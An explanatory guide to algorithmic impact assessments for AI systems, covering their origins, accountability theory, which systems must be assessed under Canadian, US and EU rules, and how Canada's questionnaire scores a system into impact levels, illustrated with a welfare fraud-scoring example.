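# Impact assessments for AI systems: how to design, carry out, review and publish them

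## What an impact assessment is and what it is meant to achieve

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented study of how an AI or automated system is likely to affect people, which an organisation carries out to inform a decision about using that system. AIAs developed from the environmental impact assessments done before building roads and gas wells. An assessor describes the system, works out whom it will affect and how it could harm them, proposes ways to make those harms rarer, milder or easier to reverse (mitigation), and gives the result to whoever must decide. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance on such assessments and extends them to effects on groups and society, and to the whole life of a system.

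Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that scores every benefit claim and sends the top five per cent to fraud investigators, who can suspend payment while they look into a claim. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The firm that sells the software is the supplier. The claimants are the affected people, and most will never know the software exists. An AIA would cover the score as well as what investigators do with it, how long a suspension lasts, and how an honest claimant pays the rent in the meantime.

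### Audits, model cards, DPIAs and registers

People often confuse impact assessments with audits, according to two British organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, cited in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021). An audit measures an existing system's behaviour against a stated standard. An auditor of the benefits software might check whether it wrongly flags disabled claimants more often than others. An AIA should use such findings, but the software could pass this test and still do a good deal of damage. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society, calls this the specification dilemma, meaning that a system can hurt people either by going wrong or by working exactly as specified. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest if it misidentifies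 someone, but even if it never errs, it can frighten people away from a protest. Similarly, software that picked out overpaid claimants with perfect accuracy might scare eligible people out of claiming.

Outside auditors also tend to lack access to a system's internals, and they cannot order anyone to change it, but they can still have influence. In 2018, the Gender Shades project showed that commercial facial recognition was least accurate on darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found that the audited products were significantly less biased than products the project had not audited (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*).

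A model card records how developers built a model, and it accompanies the model when another team adopts it. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. The welfare agency might learn from the supplier's card that the model was trained on another city's fraud cases. The card could hardly cover how a six-week suspension affects a family, because the supplier does not know what this agency's investigators will do.

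EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, restates this rule in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The board's draft form, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), begins with who controls the data, who processes it for them, which data they use, for what purposes and by what means. A European agency would almost certainly need a DPIA for the benefits software, and much of that work would carry over to an AIA, but an AIA starts from what the system does to people, whatever data it uses. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues add in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) that organisations do not share DPIAs with the public, and that the process has no built-in review by outside researchers and no way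 for an individual to contest the result. The EU AI Act has its own assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), for certain deployers of the systems it classes as high-risk.

An AI register is a public list of the systems that an organisation or government uses, with set facts about each. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and that by 2024 one survey had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide. A claimant could learn from a register entry that the benefits software exists, but the entry need not show that anyone has thought about its effects. The same paper cites a Dutch study in which only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Canada has both a register and impact assessments, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the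 federal register, treats the duty to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) as a separate requirement.

### From environmental law to AI Now's proposal

Impact assessment was in use for nearly half a century before it was applied to algorithms. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment. Data & Society describes a typical case from 2014, when the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of methane wells on federal land in Wyoming. Its consultants surveyed the air, soil, water, wildlife and archaeological remains, and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management opened their impact statement to public comment before issuing the permit.

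Privacy law adopted the impact assessment without tying it to a permit. US federal agencies must write privacy impact assessments that catalogue how they collect, handle and protect personal information, but each agency judges for itself whether its assessment is adequate.

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, published the proposal by Reisman and colleagues for restoring the outside checks. It covered only public agencies and had five steps.

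In a pre-acquisition review, the welfare agency would open its plan to the public while it could still bargain with the supplier or walk away. It would do this whether it bought the software or got it some other way. Reisman and colleagues had in mind a case in which the data firm Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement harder for the city council to notice.

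The agency then makes its disclosures in a fixed order. First, it publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system", even if it believes it has no such systems, so that outsiders can judge whether the definition is reasonable. It then discloses each system's purpose, reach, rules of use and timetable. Next, it assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and explains how it will respond. Last, it sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for instance within six months. A very broad definition would force the agency to assess its spell-checker, while a narrow one might let it leave out the benefits software on the ground that a human investigator takes the final decision.

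During the comment period, the public can ask questions and submit evidence. Welfare advisers might point out, say, that people with irregular wages look like fraudsters in the records. If the agency ignores this, the public can bring a due process challenge to an oversight body or, failing that, to a court. They can also do this if the agency has hidden a system or has let the supplier withhold information through sweeping claims of trade secrecy. Reisman and colleagues feared that without such challenges the assessment would become a formality, and they wanted a successful challenge to be able to stop the system. The agency renews the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, and the public can comment and challenge again each time. If the system and its circumstances have barely changed, a light update could be enough.

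Reisman and colleagues saw a weakness in their own proposal, which relies on work by people outside the agency. Unpaid researchers and community groups would bear what they called an "unfunded tax", and auditors paid by the agency might go easy on it. They suggested paying outside auditors and setting up an independent oversight office modelled on an inspector general. Without such measures, the rights to comment and challenge are useful mainly to people who have time to exercise them.

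### Answering to someone

Accountability requires that an agency can be challenged, even if it has already published everything. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publication alone falls short of this because no particular body has to scrutinise what the agency publishes. Consultation also falls short, because it gathers views beforehand and leaves nobody to judge what the agency then did. Without the possibility of consequences, there is only what Bovens calls the "non-committal provision of information". The consequences need not be fines, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only report is enough, provided that parliament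 can act on the report.

For the benefits software, the test is whether there is a body that can ask the agency why it suspends payments before anyone has spoken to the claimant, reject the answer, and compel action.

Bovens treats accountability as mainly retrospective, while an AIA is forward-looking, but the two are compatible. In March the agency can account for its decision to buy, though not for harms that have not happened yet. In September the forum can compare the results with what the agency predicted in March.

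Data & Society concludes from the definition that voluntary audits and transparency pledges are not accountability, because the organisation that gives the account also judges it. The report concedes that such commitments have important effects. That concession deserves some weight, because an agency that assessed its software honestly but privately, and answered to nobody, might still spot a bad suspension rule and drop it.

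### The ten components

Data & Society compared five kinds of impact assessment (environmental, fiscal, human rights, privacy, and data protection) and found ten components common to all of them. It does not recommend a single arrangement of these components because it believes each field has to work out its own, but its report lists the ways each component tends to fail.

| Component | In the benefits case | A way it can fail |
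|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy: the law or accepted norm behind the assessment | A statute obliges the agency to assess the software. | The statute is so vague that the agency sets its own terms. |
| Actor and forum | The agency answers to a regulator that can order changes. | The agency reviews itself, or the regulator has no power. |
| Catalysing event: the trigger | The plan to buy the software sets off the assessment. | An exemption for "pilots" lets the agency avoid it. |
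| Time frame | The agency finishes before it signs, and looks again after a year of use. | It assesses the software before anyone has settled the suspension rule, and never returns to it. |
| Public access | Anyone can read the report. | Secrecy or dense jargon shuts claimants out. |
| Public consultation | Claimants and welfare advisers comment while the design can still change. | Officials collect the comments and ignore them. |
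| Method | Assessors combine error rates with interviews of people whose payments stopped. | Developers fill in a closed checklist and never look at the world outside. |
| Assessors | A team independent of both agency and regulator does the work. | The team needs the agency's goodwill for its next contract. |
| Impacts | The team compares wrongful flags and days without payment with the present manual checks. | The chosen measures leave out whatever does not fit them. |
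| Harms and redress | A claimant who lost her flat after a wrongful suspension can claim compensation. | She has no way to report a harm that nobody assessed. |

The rows depend on one another. Claimants cannot comment usefully on a report unless they can read it, and an independent team cannot do its work if the supplier refuses to show it the design.

### Impact and harm

A harm is something that a person suffers, while an impact is a measure that institutions agree on so that they can act. In Data & Society's illustration, a hiring algorithm has different error rates for men and women. The difference in error rates is the impact, and unfair exclusion from a job is the harm.

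Metcalf and colleagues use this gap to argue that nobody observes an impact directly. People construct it by choosing categories and a method, and by imagining how the world would look without the project. A constructed impact can still be real. For example, the pollutants that an environmental assessor measures in a river are real, but the measurement does not include the people who fall ill downstream.

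Suppose the benefits software wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants who have no disability and 4% of those who have one, and the agency adopts the gap of two percentage points as its measure of impact. The supplier could close that gap by wrongly flagging 4% of everybody. The measured impact would fall to zero, but more honest people would go without their money. Metcalf and colleagues relate this danger to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

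They give two real examples, neither of them strictly an AIA. In 2018 Facebook commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, from which some 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants kept to the categories of the accepted human rights framework and reported impacts on security, privacy and freedom of expression, but they did not mention the refugee crisis that had prompted the assessment. They mentioned genocide twice, both times in passages about steps Facebook had taken or help it could offer. The assessment was still of some use, since Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to the military after it and a public outcry.

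The other case is closer to benefit fraud. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help screen reports of child abuse. It predicted whether the agency would receive another report about a child, and whether it would take the child into foster care. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that these outcomes are decisions by neighbours and officials, which only stand in for abuse itself. If people report some families more readily than others, the software's predictions will reflect that difference. Fraud software that learns from past investigations is open to the same objection, because it may be predicting whom investigators used to suspect. An assessor who then measured its accuracy against those past cases would be checking one proxy against another. These two cases illustrate how the problem arises, but not how common it is.

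Metcalf and colleagues see a further problem, which they call the assessor's regress. Checking that an assessment has caught the harms that matter requires knowing what those harms are, and finding them requires an assessment. They think that only a legitimate forum can break this circle, by getting regulators, companies, affected communities and independent investigators to agree that the scope is adequate. An institution then knows when it may stop, but the group may still be wrong, and people who were left out may suffer harms that nobody in the group imagined. The agency still needs measures, because without them it could not compare the software with its manual checks. Data & Society advises identifying harms before deciding how to measure impacts, and it would be sensible to record beside each measure what it leaves out.

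### Three aims

An impact assessment supplies information. As Watkins and colleagues point out, it does not itself mitigate harm, so its value depends on what people do with that information. An organisation might use it to improve a system's design, to make a better decision about whether to use the system at all, or to open the system to public scrutiny. Reisman and colleagues wanted all three. They hoped that agencies would build their own expertise, which helps with both design and decisions, and that the public would know which systems affect them, see outside researchers examine those systems, and have a chance to dispute their use.

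An assessment succeeds in its design aim when it leads to a change in the software, or in how staff use it, that prevents harm and would not otherwise have happened. For example, it has worked if it leads the welfare agency to require investigators to speak to a claimant before stopping a payment, and wrongful suspensions fall. Planned mitigations do not count as success until they are carried out and reduce harm.

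A better decision on use is harder to recognise, because approval may be the right answer. A reviewer can check whether refusal was a realistic option. This means checking whether the assessment reached the decision-maker before the contract did, whether it compared the software with carrying on as before, and whether it stated the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation and that a named person must accept or refuse. Data & Society warns that such comparisons tend to favour the project, which is definite, over an alternative that people have to imagine. Across many assessments, one would expect some refusals, or at least some conditional approvals. If an agency approves every system without conditions, either it proposes only harmless systems or it is not using the assessments to make decisions.

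Public scrutiny succeeds when someone outside finds the assessment, understands it, raises a problem and gets an answer that they can contest. Counting published documents does not show whether this happens. This aim may be the hardest to achieve, since the literature repeatedly finds, according to Peljto and colleagues, that registers do more to make officials reflect than to let outsiders scrutinise. The aims can also conflict. Officials who expect a newspaper to read their assessment may leave out doubts, which are what a designer most needs to see. An agency that wants both candour and scrutiny must decide which parts of its reasoning to publish and who outside the agency can read the rest.

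## Deciding which systems must be assessed and when

Someone must first decide whether the welfare agency's fraud software needs an assessment. The decision depends on the answers to four questions. Answering them in order saves work, because a clear "no" to either of the first two usually ends the inquiry.

1. Is the tool a covered system?
2. Does it make or shape a decision that matters to someone?
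3. Who is responsible for assessing it?
4. If it is already in use, has it changed enough to need a new assessment?

Canada, the US federal government and the EU have different rules on which AI systems must be assessed and when. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds about 97 federal institutions, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains when it applies. US federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025). In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from certain deployers, including some private ones. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026, and the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, lists the amendment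 as in force. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text.

### Covered systems

Canada's directive covers the widest range of technology. It applies to any automated system that replaces or assists human judgement in an administrative decision, whether the system uses a neural network, a regression or a list of rules. It leaves out systems that only do calculations or apply criteria that a law already states plainly, such as a minimum age of 18. The system must also be in production, meaning that its output affects real clients. This includes a pilot on fifty real applications but not a trial on sample data.

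The American memorandum and the EU Act cover only AI. Vought excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, but he sets no minimum complexity. A formula with five weights is therefore AI if a computer learned the weights from old fraud cases, but not if an official chose them. The EU Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), some automated decision systems fall outside this definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

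Some organisations are exempt whatever software they use. Canada's directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, and the American rules on high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies. All three sets of rules also exclude national security systems, although the Canadian guide urges departments to comply as far as secrecy allows.

### Decisions that matter

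Canada's directive sets a low threshold. It applies if a system contributes at any point to an administrative decision, which is any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It still applies when an officer makes the final decision, if the software gave her a score, a recommendation or even a summary of the file. The Government of Canada lists opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, so software that a federal department used to flag possible fraud would be covered even before any payment was stopped.

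The American threshold is higher. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
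- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and classified information

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the movement of vehicles, crime forecasting and federal hiring. One category covers government benefits and expressly includes fraud detection. If the welfare agency were federal, its software would therefore be presumed high-impact.

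Under the EU Act, the agency has to check both the system and the deployer. The system must be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must assess high-risk systems in all of these areas except critical infrastructure. Other companies come under Article 27 only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that screens job applicants with AI therefore has other duties for high-risk systems, but it does not have to carry out an FRIA. Article 27 also does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift.

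A supplier can also argue that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. The law firm William Fry reports that the draft guidelines treat the four conditions as a complete list and read them narrowly. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that a supplier cannot exempt one component of a larger system if the components' joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

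The benefits software would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Arguing that the software only suggests whom to investigate would be a weak objection when the investigation itself can stop payments. An exemption also looks unavailable, since scoring claimants on their personal records is very likely profiling.

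### How "principal basis" lets a system out

Vought's memorandum does not define "principal basis". Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and software uses a score to send 5,000 of them to investigators, who suspend 2,000 payments. An official who wants to keep the software outside the rules can argue that the investigators cleared the other 3,000, so their judgement was the principal basis for each suspension. A critic can reply that nobody investigated the remaining 95,000, so the 2,000 people lost their payments partly because of the score. Both describe the process accurately, but they are considering different decisions. The score is plainly the principal basis for choosing whom to investigate, but perhaps not for suspending payments.

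The memorandum allows the official's reading. According to a footnote, AI can be part of the process in a category presumed to be high-impact without being high-impact itself, because its output may not be a principal basis for the decision. The presumption is also partly circular, since it covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is the point in dispute. However, the memorandum's account of risk includes AI that merely informs a decision.

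The official cannot rely on an investigator's signature alone, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. To take a system out of a presumed category, the official must send written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, who can later overrule the decision, and the agency must publish a summary. The reasons would be more convincing if they included how often investigators depart from the score and what they read before doing so. Some agencies reclassified systems in April 2026, the month of the compliance deadline.

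The same argument would be harder to make in Europe, where a system is exempt only if it does not *materially influence* the outcome. Software can influence an outcome materially without being the principal basis for it. The argument would fail in Canada, where assisting the officer is enough to bring a system under the rules. Canadian officials would have to argue instead that the software only applies plain statutory rules and leaves no judgement to replace, and they could not argue that about a fraud score.

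### Who is responsible

In Canada and the US, the government body that uses the system must assess it. Each American agency also has a chief AI officer who tracks the high-impact uses and a named official who accepts the risk.

Under EU law, the supplier decides whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities, and the deployer carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A welfare agency may therefore first learn from the supplier's paperwork that it must carry one out. If the supplier has wrongly classified the software as exempt, the agency may never start an assessment, so it would be wise to check the classification before signing the contract.

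The supplier's classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which authorities judge from the instructions, contracts, technical documents and sales material together. According to the European Commission, a supplier cannot avoid high-risk status by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the supplier's legal duties as well as its own if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This would happen if the agency bought a general tool for spotting odd patterns in accounts, which was not high-risk, and used it to decide who keeps a benefit.

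### Systems already in use

Vought's memorandum covers both new and existing AI. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices, which include an impact assessment. An agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply, unless it has a waiver or the use qualifies as a small pilot. Canada's directive exempts systems that a department developed or bought before 1 April 2020, unless the department significantly modifies them.

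In 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement includes Article 27 (Chapter III, Section 3), which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. The new date for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028, does not affect FRIAs.

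Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A European welfare agency that starts using its fraud software in November 2027 can therefore wait until August 2030 to complete the FRIA if nobody changes the design, while an agency that starts using a newly launched product in January 2028 must complete the FRIA first.

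The grace period is more generous than it looks because it applies to a type and model of system. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, the relevant date is when the first unit reached the EU market. A bank could apparently buy a credit-scoring product in 2029 without having to do a FRIA if the supplier had launched that model before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design. The Commission's draft guidelines, from May 2026, still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 for existing systems.

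### Changes that call for a new assessment

Under the Canadian guide, a department needs a new or updated assessment if, for example, it upgrades the system's analytical abilities, changes the population the system affects, or uses the system for a related or different service. It does not need one for changes such as routine maintenance, security patches, a move to another server, or retraining that leaves the model's analysis and functioning much the same.

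Under the American definition, a "significant modification" is an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that meaningfully changes the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading.

The EU Act has three separate measures of change, which are easy to confuse:

- A deployer must update its FRIA when it considers that any required element has changed, such as the groups affected or the way staff use the system.
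- A "substantial modification" is a change that the supplier did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A deployer that makes one to a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties.
- A significant change in design ends the grace period for an older system.

If the welfare agency extended its software from housing benefit to disability benefit, all three jurisdictions would expect it to review its assessment. If it instead left the software unchanged but lengthened suspensions from six weeks to twelve, the change might not count in Canada, where the examples concern modifications to the system. It would count under the American definition, which includes the conditions of use, and a European agency would have to revise its account of the possible harm. The American approach is the most practical of the three because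 an assessor can go through the old assessment and mark each statement that the change has made false.

### Private companies in December 2026

Canada's directive and Vought's memorandum do not require private companies to carry out assessments, though a firm that sells to either government can expect questions from its customers. Article 27 applies to the kinds of private company described above, but only from 2 December 2027. Until then a European bank or insurer has no duty to carry out an FRIA, although it may already need a DPIA for the same system. The AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. A company that operates in Colorado, California or South Korea has to check the current official text of the rules there, because none of the three tests in this section determines its duties under them.

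### Three borderline cases

| Tool | Canada | US memorandum | EU Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that only sorts files | In scope if the machine works out the criteria, for example to rank cases by complexity. Out if it follows rules in legislation, such as age or province. | Usually out, because a place in the queue is seldom a principal basis for the decision. | Usually exempt as a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. |
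| Chatbot that advises staff | In scope if it recommends what to do in a case. | In scope only if its advice is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. | In scope if a public body uses it to judge eligibility. Probably out if it only looks up the rules. |
| Spreadsheet of fixed rules | In scope if the rules contain officials' own judgement. Out if it does sums or applies plain statutory criteria. | Out, because a system of purely human-written rules is not AI. | Usually out, because it infers nothing. |

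The sorting software can cause harm when there are more files than staff can handle. Suppose an office can open 300 applications a day, receives 400, and closes the scheme when the budget runs out. The applicants at the bottom of the list get nothing, even though no official refused them. An assessor could fairly argue that the ranking was the principal basis for that result, even under the American test. In the EU, Annex III expressly includes software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, where a person's place in the queue can decide whether they live.

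Whether the chatbot must be assessed depends largely on how people use and sell it. An officer who asks it to find a regulation and then reads the regulation is still making her own decision. An officer rushing to close cases may paste in the file and copy out the answer. The American test treats these two uses differently, so an agency has to find out how its staff use the chatbot. In the EU, the supplier's description also matters. If a supplier presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose.

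Defining scope by technology can exclude a harmful tool because it is simple. Suppose an official uses a spreadsheet to give claimants three points for irregular wages and two for a recent change of address, and sends everyone with five points to the investigators. This could do the same damage to the same people as a trained model, but only the Canadian directive would clearly cover it. European officials should not assume that a tool falls outside the Act just because it follows fixed rules, since the Digital Omnibus includes symbolic AI and expert systems in its list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

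### Narrow or broad triggers

One argument for narrow triggers is that full assessments take a lot of staff time. If an agency has 200 automated tools and each assessment takes 15 working days, assessing them all would take 3,000 days, or nearly 14 years of one person's work. If only 20 of the tools affect serious decisions, assessing those would take 300 days, and the agency would have time to interview claimants instead of just filling in forms. Vought wants the fewest requirements that still make AI use trustworthy, in proportion to the risk. Canada leaves research out of its directive so as not to burden researchers or discourage experiments. Narrow triggers may also help reviewers concentrate, since someone who has just read 180 reports on spam filters and form checkers may not give the fraud software the scrutiny it needs.

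Supporters of broad triggers can answer that the agency does not know which 20 tools matter until it has looked at all 200. The people who classify a tool often want to use it, and a narrow trigger gives them a reason to describe it as minor. An official who looked only for AI that makes decisions would miss both the sorting software and the points spreadsheet.

The two sides could agree more easily on screening than on full assessments. If the agency spent half a day screening each of its 200 tools and then fully assessed 20, the work would take 400 days. The screening could record which decision the tool feeds into, what staff would do without it, and what happens to someone when it is wrong. EU law already requires something similar. A supplier that exempts its own Annex III system must write down its reasons before sale and register the system. The Government of Canada also suggests that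 departments consider following the directive voluntarily for AI outside its scope. An agency that did so would assess the points spreadsheet wherever it was used, because the claimants it flags lose their money in the same way.

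## Scoring a system by questionnaire: Canada's method

A Canadian department whose system falls under the directive must fill in a questionnaire that scores the system's risks. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. The May 2026 version of the questionnaire, called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a central government office, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance.

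Many questions offer a fixed set of answers, each worth a number of points. The Government of Canada publishes the tool's code, which gives the points in each answer's label, so anyone can look up what a "yes" is worth. The points for the risk answers add up to a raw impact score, and those for the mitigation answers add up to a separate mitigation score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Typical subjects |
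|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | public scrutiny, disadvantaged groups among the clients |
| System | 9 | 17 | who built it, whether a manual alternative exists |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | the field, such as health, immigration or social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | rights, dignity, health, money, how long effects last |
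| Data | 16 | 55 | personal information, security classification, number of sources |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | whom the department consulted, and what they objected to |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

The questionnaire's measure of risk gives slightly more points to data than to impact, so a system can score highly because it draws sensitive records from several databases. Software that refused people a pension after reading one short form would score fewer points for data, though the refusal would do just as much harm.

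### From a score to a level

A system's impact level depends on its "current score", which equals the raw score unless the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum. In that case, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The maximum mitigation score is 77, so a department needs at least 62 points to get the deduction. The tool then assigns the level from the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I (little to no impact) is 25% or less, Level II (moderate) is 26% to 50%, Level III (high) is 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) is 76% or more.

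Suppose the welfare agency were a Canadian federal department and its fraud software had a raw score of 95.

| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction from the raw score | none | 14.25 |
| Current score | 95 | 80.75 |
| Share of 169 | 56.2% | 47.8% |
| Impact level | III | II |

The 62nd point changes the level. The agency would get no credit for scoring 61 points or fewer, and no further credit for scoring more than 62.

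The deduction does not change the level for most raw scores. It moves a system down from Level II to Level I if the raw score is between 44 and 49, from III to II between 87 and 99, and from IV to III between 129 and 149. A system with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III however much its department does to reduce the risks. The published ranges also leave small gaps. A score of 85 is 50.3%, which falls between the ranges for Levels II and III, and the Secretariat's page gives no rule for rounding. A department with that score would do well to ask the Secretariat which level applies before planning its safeguards.

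### What each level requires

The table below follows the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which proposed amendments in November 2024. Departments should take their exact duties from Appendix C of the directive in force.

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice that a system makes or assists the decision | As Level I | The notice also directs clients to the published explanation | As Level III |
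| Explanation | A public account of how the system works in general | Also individual reasons for any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one | At least two |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | General, according to role | As Level I | Technical and recurring | As Level III |
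| Human role | The system may decide alone, but staff check quality and can override it | As Level I | A human takes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | Assistant Deputy Minister | Assistant Deputy Minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An Assistant Deputy Minister is a senior official responsible for the programme, the deputy head is the department's top official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. Before this proposal, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no specific approval at Levels I and II. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results, getting legal advice and telling people how to challenge a decision.

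If the welfare agency scored a 62nd mitigation point, the directive would no longer require a human to make each final decision to suspend a payment. An Assistant Deputy Minister, rather than the deputy head, could approve the software, and staff would no longer need recurring technical training. The agency would still need an expert reviewer and would have to give claimants individual reasons.

### How mitigation affects the level

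The 15% deduction depends on answers that a department gives in the questionnaire, before the project has an impact level. The level then comes with its own safeguards, but the Secretariat states that carrying them out "does not alter the impact level" of the project. Only a new assessment with updated information can change it.

The two overlap because some measures count in the questionnaire and are also compulsory. For instance, the directive requires Gender-based Analysis Plus, an analysis of effects on different groups, from Level II upwards. The questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) asks whether the department has carried out such an analysis of its data and whether the findings are public.

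A department must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. Suppose the agency begins at Level III with 60 mitigation points. It carries out and publishes the required analysis, and can then answer "yes" to two more questions. If each answer is worth one point, it reaches 62 points and the second assessment puts the software at Level II. The safeguards required at Level III have then helped the agency qualify for the lighter requirements of Level II.

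That can be reasonable if the measure reduces harm. Better data, for example, may lead to fewer wrongful suspensions. Other scored measures are less closely tied to the harm claimants suffer. A department also earns points for logging the occasions when staff override the system. An investigator can use such a log to reconstruct a mistake, but it does not shorten a suspension. If the log supplied the 62nd point, it would still help to remove the requirement that a person make the decision.

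The design version of the questionnaire also asks about intentions, such as whether the department will test its data for bias. The implementation version asks whether it has a process for doing so. For the second assessment, the department therefore has to check that it did what it planned. If it copied its earlier answers, it would be claiming credit for work it had not done.

### Answering when nobody knows

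If the answer to a question is unknown, the Secretariat tells departments to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a doubtful measure earns no points, but incautious for risk questions, because an unknown danger is scored as though it were absent. The two effects seldom cancel out, since every risk point counts while mitigation points count only if they total at least 62.

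The effect can be large early in a project. A completed assessment from Canada's immigration department, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), shows the points for each answer in an older version of the tool. Using data from several sources, connecting to other IT systems, and making assessments that require judgement each added four points. If the points were the same today and the welfare agency had not settled these three matters, it would answer "no" to each. Its raw score would fall by 12 points, from 95 to 83 (49.1% of the maximum), and the software would start at Level II.

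The instruction is defensible because the early result is only provisional, and many harmless projects would start at Level III or IV if departments chose the highest score for everything they did not know. But departments also use the early result to plan. The agency might sign a contract and set its staffing for Level II, then learn shortly before launch that a human must make every decision. By then, the officials who have to report the higher score may also be under pressure to find a lower one.

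The revised questionnaire reduces the problem in a few places by offering "unsure" as an answer. A department can choose it when asked whether the training data represents the clients or contains biases that could lead to discrimination, and must then explain why. This is much better than a department reporting "no bias" when it hasn't checked.

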